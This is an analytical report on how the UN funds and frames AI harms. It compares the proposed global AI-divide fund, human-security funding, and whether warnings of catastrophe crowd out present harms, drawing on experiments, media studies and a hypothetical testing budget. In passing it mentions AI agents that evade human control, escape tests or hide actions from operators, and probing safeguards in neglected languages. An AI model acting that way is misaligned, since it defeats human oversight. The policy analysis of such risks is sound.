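The largest sum requested for AI at the UN is for narrowing the AI divide. In September 2024 the Advisory Body recommended a global fund and estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year. In the Compact, adopted the same month, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took this recommendation into account. Their request therefore excluded a mandatory charge on all members from the start.

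Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which proposed an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, to be spent over two to four years. That is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, which is consistent with the Advisory Body's estimate but much less precise. By February 2026 he had settled on the top of the range. "Our target is 3 billion US dollars," he said at an AI summit in India, according to the United Nations, and he called this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

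The sum of $3 billion equals 87% of the UN's regular budget for 2026, which pays for much of the Secretariat's work, from human rights to disarmament. To finance the fund through that budget, governments would have to nearly double their contributions to it.

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, from tier 0, with almost no AI capacity, to tier 4, where companies build advanced models. The fund would mainly help tier 0 countries reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and usable models, develop a national strategy, and take part in international work on AI. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, each would receive about $33 million.

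A UN fund could still be needed even though others have announced far more money for AI. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment. Guterres said that several announcements did not make clear where the money would come from, and that a significant share of existing funds focused on one country or subregion. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing. Private investors are unlikely to fill the gap, because countries with unreliable electricity and few trained engineers offer little prospect of a return.

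He suggested several ways to raise the money:

- Technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of some transactions.
- Governments could sign binding pledges for future years, and the fund could sell bonds against them to get the money sooner. The vaccine alliance Gavi does this, with pledges lasting 10 to 20 years.
- Creditors could cancel part of a poor country's debt if its government spent the same amount on AI capacity.
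- Development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants.

The first idea depends on very broad participation. To raise $3 billion at the higher rate, platforms would have to include $6 trillion of transactions, roughly the value of a year's online retail sales worldwide. At the lower rate, they would need $30 trillion. Guterres cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. Governments that joined that scheme could make passengers pay, whereas technology companies could refuse to make a voluntary contribution.

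Bonds are better suited to funding vaccines than computers. A vaccinated child stays protected for years, but AI chips become outdated quickly, so governments could still be paying in 2040 for machines that nobody had used since 2032. Bonds would make more sense for training people than for buying computers.

By July 2026 the fund was still a proposal. Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for it, and the account of his speech in Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) mentions no pledges. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for a separate UN-supported network on AI capacity. A government can nominate a centre it already runs, which costs far less than contributing to the fund. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a progress page for the Compact, marks the action on AI financing as "completed", although the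 Secretary-General had completed only the 2025 report on how to raise the money.

By the test used here, the fund's purpose is mostly development. The parts that count as human security are Guterres's proposals to pay for data in neglected languages and for training officials to write rules based on human rights. He did not mention loss of control or biological weapons, which a fund for basic capacity was never meant to address. The UN's biggest financial request for AI therefore has almost nothing to do with the danger that the Security Council discussed in September 2026.

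### The Trust Fund for Human Security

Human security already has its own UN fund. Japan and the Secretariat set up the UN Trust Fund for Human Security in 1999, and Japan has been its main donor. The fund pays UN agencies to work together on problems such as poverty, displacement and disasters, usually in particular communities.

There appears to be no public total for AI projects in the Trust Fund for Human Security. The fund may still have paid for some, because a project on flood warnings or crop disease could use AI without having it in the title. In his 2025 report on financing, Guterres wrote that another UN fund, the Joint SDG Fund, had difficulty raising private money, had little AI expertise, and did not always pay governments directly. He did not mention the Trust Fund. This omission fits the Secretariat's habit of keeping its human security work separate from its AI work.

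Japan supports the Trust Fund and has done more than any other government to fund human security at the UN. It also helped fund the Scientific Panel, whose first thematic brief was on loss of control.

### Spending outside the UN

Some national governments spend much more on AI safety than the UN does. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. This was more than 30 times what Guterres requested for the whole Global Digital Compact in 2025. In 2024 Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Both institutes study severe risks from advanced AI, but the British one also works on crime, so not all of this money goes to catastrophic risk.

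Foundations pay for work under both framings. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had long funded work on catastrophic risk, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call. That October, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give people more say over AI in areas such as work, education and democracy. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes a smaller joint fund whose partners care about social justice, democracy and human rights.

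These figures show that donors will fund either kind of work, and that a single foundation can spend more on AI than the UN's regular budget does, without needing approval from 193 governments. They don't show which framing attracts more money overall, because they cover different periods and some are pledges rather than spending.

### Seven harms compared

UN budgets list money by department and programme, so most spending on a particular AI harm is included in a larger sum. "None identified" in the table means no separate amount is visible, though UN staff may still spend time on the subject.

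| Harm | UN report | Mandate | Forum | Dedicated money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Scientific Panel's September 2026 brief | None by name; safe AI and human oversight are Dialogue topics | Global Dialogue, Security Council | None identified |
| AI-aided biological weapons | Part of the Panel's July 2026 report | Biological Weapons Convention; biosecurity work in the UN disarmament office | Meetings of the convention's parties | None identified for AI |
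| Autonomous weapons | Secretary-General's 2024 report on governments' views | Assembly resolutions since 2023; drafting mandate for 2027 and 2028 | CCW expert group, First Committee | CCW parties pay for its meetings |
| Deepfake abuse | Part of the Panel's July 2026 report | Compact's passages on child safety and online violence against women | Global Dialogue, Human Rights Council | None identified |
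| Job loss | UNDP's 2025 report; part of the Panel's July 2026 report | Research request in resolution 78/265 | Global Dialogue, International Labour Organization | None identified |
| Surveillance | UN human rights office's 2021 report on privacy | The office's standing mandate on human rights | Human Rights Council | Part of the office's regular budget; no separate amount |
| Language exclusion | Part of the Panel's July 2026 report | "Linguistic" implications are a Dialogue topic | Global Dialogue | None secured; the proposed Global Fund would cover language data |

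None of the seven harms has a large UN budget of its own, and they differ more in what their mandates require. The CCW's expert group has to produce a text on autonomous weapons within two years. Delegates at the Global Dialogue may discuss loss of control, deepfakes, jobs and languages, but they don't have to produce anything on any one of them.

Biological weapons are an unusual case because governments banned them long before AI could help anyone make them. The United Nations lists "emerging biosecurity risks" among the disarmament office's tasks for 2026, and the office's staff can take up AI under that heading without a new resolution. But the convention that bans the weapons has no inspectors to enforce it.

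### Where attention and money part company

Loss of control over AI gained attention fastest. Within three days in September 2026, it was the subject of a Scientific Panel brief and a ministerial meeting of the Security Council. Neither required much new spending, because the Panel was already at work and the Council meets regularly. A body to test frontier models or verify companies' promises would cost far more and would need a mandate that the United States opposes.

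Ministers rarely make surveillance the main subject of a meeting on AI, but the UN human rights office has permanent staff, a legal basis in existing treaties and a share of the regular budget. Its staff can investigate a government's use of facial recognition even in a year when no leader mentions it. General budget cuts can also end their work, even if nobody has decided that surveillance matters less.

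The AI divide gets plenty of attention and has by far the largest funding request, but no money had visibly followed by July 2026. Developing countries can win General Assembly votes on the subject, but those votes can't make rich countries or companies fund it. Funding to address language exclusion depends on whether that request is met, because its most obvious UN source is a fund that does not yet exist.

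More money would do little to advance talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats already have meetings, a mandate and a deadline, but they lack the agreement of Russia and the United States.

Several causes other than framing could produce these differences. Remedies vary greatly in cost, from a 20-page brief to a computing centre. Only some harms had a UN office before AI became a concern. The UN was also running short of money when it took on this work, and donors fund what interests them.

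Even donors' interests are a poor predictor of what the UN produces. The Panel's only private donor belongs to The Omidyar Group, and an initiative of that group is also linked to the European AI & Society Fund, which works on rights and democracy. The Panel's first brief was on runaway agents, but if that donor had chosen the subject, deepfakes or surveillance would have been more likely.

The two scientific panels are the closest to a fair comparison. Governments received a regular-budget estimate for a 21-member panel on nuclear war, a catastrophic danger, while the 40-member panel on AI, which has a much broader brief, had to rely on existing staff and donors. Governments may find it easier to pay for the study of a catastrophe, but timing alone could explain the difference. They considered the nuclear panel in late 2024, before the deepest cuts, and set up the AI panel eight months later,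 when the UN was already planning to cut staff.

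## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

UN bodies have little money and few specialists for AI, so work on one harm could take resources from work on another. Many critics of the existential risk framing argue that attention to a possible future disaster already leaves less time, expertise and money for helping people whom AI is harming now.

### The crowding-out claim

Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms depends on how much attention those harms would have received without it. Suppose governments spent ten hours of UN meetings on AI in one year, eight of them on present harms. Three years later they spent 40 hours, 20 of them on present harms. The share fell from 80% to 50%, but the time rose from eight hours to 20. If governments would have spent 25 hours on present harms without any warnings of catastrophe, the warnings reduced that time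 by five hours. If they would have spent only 12, because the warnings persuaded ministers to attend, the warnings added eight.

The best-known version of the argument is a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which advised people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists several others who make the case. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and lost privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use the subject to look responsible and politicians use it to hide their failures on current harms.

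Another version of this objection concerns poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises rich parties in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also argues that more attention to immediate harms would not be enough, because the usual list of those harms fits the global South badly too. A UN meeting that dropped extinction from its agenda could therefore still ignore misinformation in Kenya.

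### Those who call it a false choice

Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, accepts that resources are limited but denies that governments must therefore choose between existential and near-term risks. She considers the UN one of the best places to discuss both, because most other meetings on AI have mainly involved countries that can build it. This is a good reason to hold the discussion at the UN, but an official with one free post would still have to choose between a biosecurity expert and a specialist in children's rights.

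Swoboda and colleagues test the claim more closely. They break it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, dominance of the debate by technology executives, corporate messages about the future, and laws aimed at future AI. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they find the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. On legislation, they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

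Their evidence suggests that a large diversion is unlikely, at least up to 2024. But it mostly shows that attention to present harms did not fall, and that attention might have grown faster without competition from talk of catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some real trade-offs, since removing biased or toxic material from training data may do little about existential risk. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but their argument can be judged without assuming they are neutral.

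### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

The best direct evidence comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and had 10,800 participants in total, with samples balanced for gender and ideology. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

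Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from the control group's. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

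| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
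| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, although only one rise was statistically significant. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

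The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed the threshold. Critics would predict this effect, since biased hiring may seem less important to someone who has just read about extinction. It disappeared in the larger Study 3, so chance is a plausible explanation. But Study 2 was the only one with British participants, and a difference between the countries could have contributed.

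### From public opinion to diplomats and budgets

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people become less concerned about present harms. A participant can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but institutions have to set priorities. A Security Council president has to pick a theme, for example, and the Scientific Panel had to publish one brief first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

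Another limitation is that the control group read nothing. The experiments therefore measured the effect of adding headlines about catastrophe, but in a newspaper or a two-hour meeting, an item on extinction usually replaces something else. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of briefings by the same experts.

Talk of catastrophe could distract diplomats less or more than it does survey participants. Diplomats follow instructions from their capitals, and one alarming speech may not change those instructions. But a small mission may send the same person to every meeting on AI, and that person cannot attend a session on loss of control and one on children's safety at the same time.

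The UN record offers evidence on both sides. Far more delegations mentioned AI in the general debate in 2026 than in 2022, so there was more attention to divide between catastrophic risks and present harms. But France chose frontier AI as the topic of the Security Council's September 2026 meeting, which left less room for discussion of unequal access, a concern African ministers had raised a year earlier. Algeria and Sierra Leone had left the Council by then, which may also explain why the issue received less attention.

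### What documents, news and research papers show

A few researchers have measured attention directly, though none of them studied the UN. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. They had an AI model score how thoroughly each document covered 24 risks. Security flaws, unreliable systems and failures of governance received more coverage than socioeconomic and environmental harms. But the neglected risks also included harmful interactions among AI agents, a concern of people worried about catastrophe.

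MIT researchers found a similar pattern in about 1,000 documents, most of them from the same American collection. Privacy and transparency were among the five most covered risks, and concentration of power was among the five least covered. Neither framing dominates this agenda. The collection leaves out general laws on discrimination or consumer protection, so it understates how much governments already do about some present harms.

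The omission of concentrated power is striking because experts rank it highly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The largest share, 26.8%, chose weapons and cyberattacks, while 23.5% chose concentrated power and 22.1% chose disinformation. These leading risks include both present and catastrophic harms.

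News coverage gives little support to the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, classified the negative effects of AI described in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The share of articles that mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harms ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa. The category that contains most stories about loss of control never exceeded about 21%, and it also includes ordinary failures such as weak guardrails. The sample excludes paywalled articles, which may matter because officials read some of those newspapers.

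Opinion pages in Sweden also gave more attention to short-term risks. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found 74 opinion articles about AI up to October 2023, of which 31 focused on short-term risks and 11 on long-term ones. Articles on short-term risk increased most after the release of ChatGPT. No politician or campaign group in the sample wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it, an example of how a few persistent authors can make a subject look more dominant than it is.

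Coverage may also have become vaguer. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that unexplained references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" became more frequent after ChatGPT. Readers of such articles learn that AI is dangerous but not who needs protection, which helps neither framing.

Published research is the closest thing to a measure of expertise. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by vocabulary and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics, and 609 that mixed the two. So safety research, much of which has nothing to do with extinction, has not overwhelmed research on bias and fairness. Researchers mostly collaborate within their own field, with 83% of collaborations between authors in the same category, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had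 used the vocabulary of both fields.

There seems to be no comparable study of funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found continued support for organisations working on AI ethics, and foundations have since announced large programmes under both framings. These cases show that funding for work on present harms continued, but only donors know what they would have funded without the talk of catastrophe.

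Whether a harm gets attention may depend more on whether an institution already works on it than on competition with other harms. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post that scores governance instruments, found that alignment and control scored highest, but only just enough to count as "mentioned". The post attributes their lead to the fact that AI companies already do this work, whereas addressing job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. The scoring is informal, but the explanation fits the UN, which has a permanent office working on surveillance but none for most other AI harms.

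### Has development language kept catastrophe off the agenda?

People worried about catastrophe can make the opposite complaint. They can point to the Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI, which are full of development language, and to the Group of 77's silence in Geneva on the Scientific Panel's warnings about loss of control. Roytburg and Miller note that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risks.

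This account is plausible for negotiations but poor for the UN as a whole. In September 2026, when development language was as common as ever, a serious incident and a willing Council president were enough for both the Panel and the Security Council to take up loss of control.

Less talk of development would also leave other obstacles in place, such as US opposition to global governance and the exclusion of military AI. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* assumes that current multilateral efforts are insufficient for the most severe risks, but acknowledges that readers may want a more detailed case for this. Even if the efforts are insufficient, that does not show that development language is the cause. Human security is an even less likely cause, since the phrase hardly appears in these texts.

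### What a security framing gains and costs

Either side can win attention by calling AI a security matter. Research on securitisation suggests that this works but is hard to control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a security framing widens the range of policies the public will accept and involves powerful government departments. They think governments would probably need that framing to register and monitor every AI model above a certain capability, but not to make companies report large training runs, because regulators already make similar demands of airlines and drug makers.

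One drawback of framing AI as a catastrophic risk is that security institutions may take charge of it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared a 2019 report by a US national security commission on AI with President Biden's 2023 executive order. Military terms made up 10.7% of the coded passages in the report and 1.6% in the order, while regulation accounted for 3.3% and 20.3% respectively. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Two documents cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that the institution in charge shapes the response. At the UN, moving a subject from the General Assembly to the Security Council would also reduce the number of governments with a vote from 193 to 15.

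Officials who treat AI as a threat can bypass normal procedures, keep information from the public and move money away from other priorities. They may also race rival countries to develop it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended building artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a scenario in which a country attacks a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead.

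Measures taken for national security can still make everyone safer, depending on whether governments fear the technology or each other. A government that fears a biological attack may require AI companies to limit what their models reveal about pathogens, which protects other countries too. The United States ended its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and a worldwide ban came later.

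Treating AI as a risk to manage avoids some of these dangers, but it can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves. It is probably still the better choice for the UN, because it lets ordinary regulators, poor countries and the public take part.

Governments can even compete over how to define the danger. In the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a Tsinghua University academic argued that the United States stressed existential risk, Europe ethics and China a global public good, each to its own advantage. Six days later in the Security Council, the US representative mocked "so-called" existential risks. The academic was right that governments use definitions strategically, but overestimated how settled the American definition was.

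### Attempts to join the framings

The simplest way to combine the framings is to treat extinction as the worst possible failure of human security. Governments could then use a term they accepted in 2012, but that term gives no special weight to small probabilities and provides no basis for binding restrictions on frontier AI.

Nathan Sears's concept of "existential security" makes humankind the thing to protect. He later concluded, in a 2023 dissertation summarised by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, that earlier attempts to treat dangers to humanity as security threats had failed mainly because of rivalry between great powers. No authority can act for humanity, so existential security works only when the strongest states agree to it.

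*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could worsen other existential risks. Disinformation, for instance, could leave governments less able to cooperate in a nuclear crisis. This argument gives both camps a reason to act on disinformation, but it bases concern about present harms on what they might lead to. A patient whose prescription is mistranslated in Tigrinya needs protection even though the error probably does not affect humanity's survival.

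Shared measures require less agreement on philosophy. Roytburg and Miller propose tests in which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly. They add that methods safety researchers developed to examine the inner workings of models could help auditors find bias. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers AI's effects on society and the risk of loss of control in the same chapter on risk assessment.

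Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to share, since the same office could receive reports of a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and of an agent that escaped a test. People would still argue over the details. Advocates of human security would want a public register that accepts complaints from victims in their own languages, while those concerned with loss of control would want companies to report near misses within hours, including those with no victims, and might accept confidentiality to get those reports. One office could run both channels, but it would need different staff for each.

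### One testing budget, two priorities

Both sides also support independent testing, but their priorities for it still differ. Suppose a UN-backed centre has 600 working days to test a new model. Fluent speakers need 20 days to check its medical and mental health answers in one language. Specialists need 300 days to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and 200 to test whether it evades human control. These figures are invented, but a real centre would also have to divide limited time between such tests.

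| Plan | Languages tested | Dangerous capabilities tested |
|---|---|---|
| Languages first | 30 | None |
| Capabilities first | 5 | Biological weapons and evasion of control |
| Split | 15 | Biological weapons only |

A human security analyst would probably start with languages, because AI mistranslations are already happening, but would have to decide which languages to cover. Even a plan focused on languages would miss Tigrinya if it covered only the 30 largest. Choosing languages by how badly the model performs in them and how much their speakers rely on the model would protect more of those at risk.

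An existential risk analyst would prioritize testing for dangerous capabilities, because developers cannot recall a model once anyone has been able to download it. Developers can correct a bad translation after release, though too late for some patients. The two kinds of testing need different experts, biologists for dangerous capabilities and Tigrinya speakers for translation, so they compete for money far more than for expertise.

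Some tests would serve both purposes. Safeguards tend to be weaker in neglected languages, so the centre could check whether a request for help with a pathogen succeeds in Tigrinya after failing in English. Such a result would expose a gap in the safeguards, but it would not show whether the model can translate "antibiotics" or whether it hides its actions from its operators.

Regulators could reduce the conflict by setting different deadlines. They could require tests for dangerous capabilities before a model is released, and tests in a particular language before anyone uses the model for medical advice in that language. The developer would pay for both. The language rule would apply the Scientific Panel's conclusion about high-stakes uses. But a company that expects little revenue from Tigrinya speakers could decline to pay for the test, and clinics serving those speakers would have to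 do without the model.
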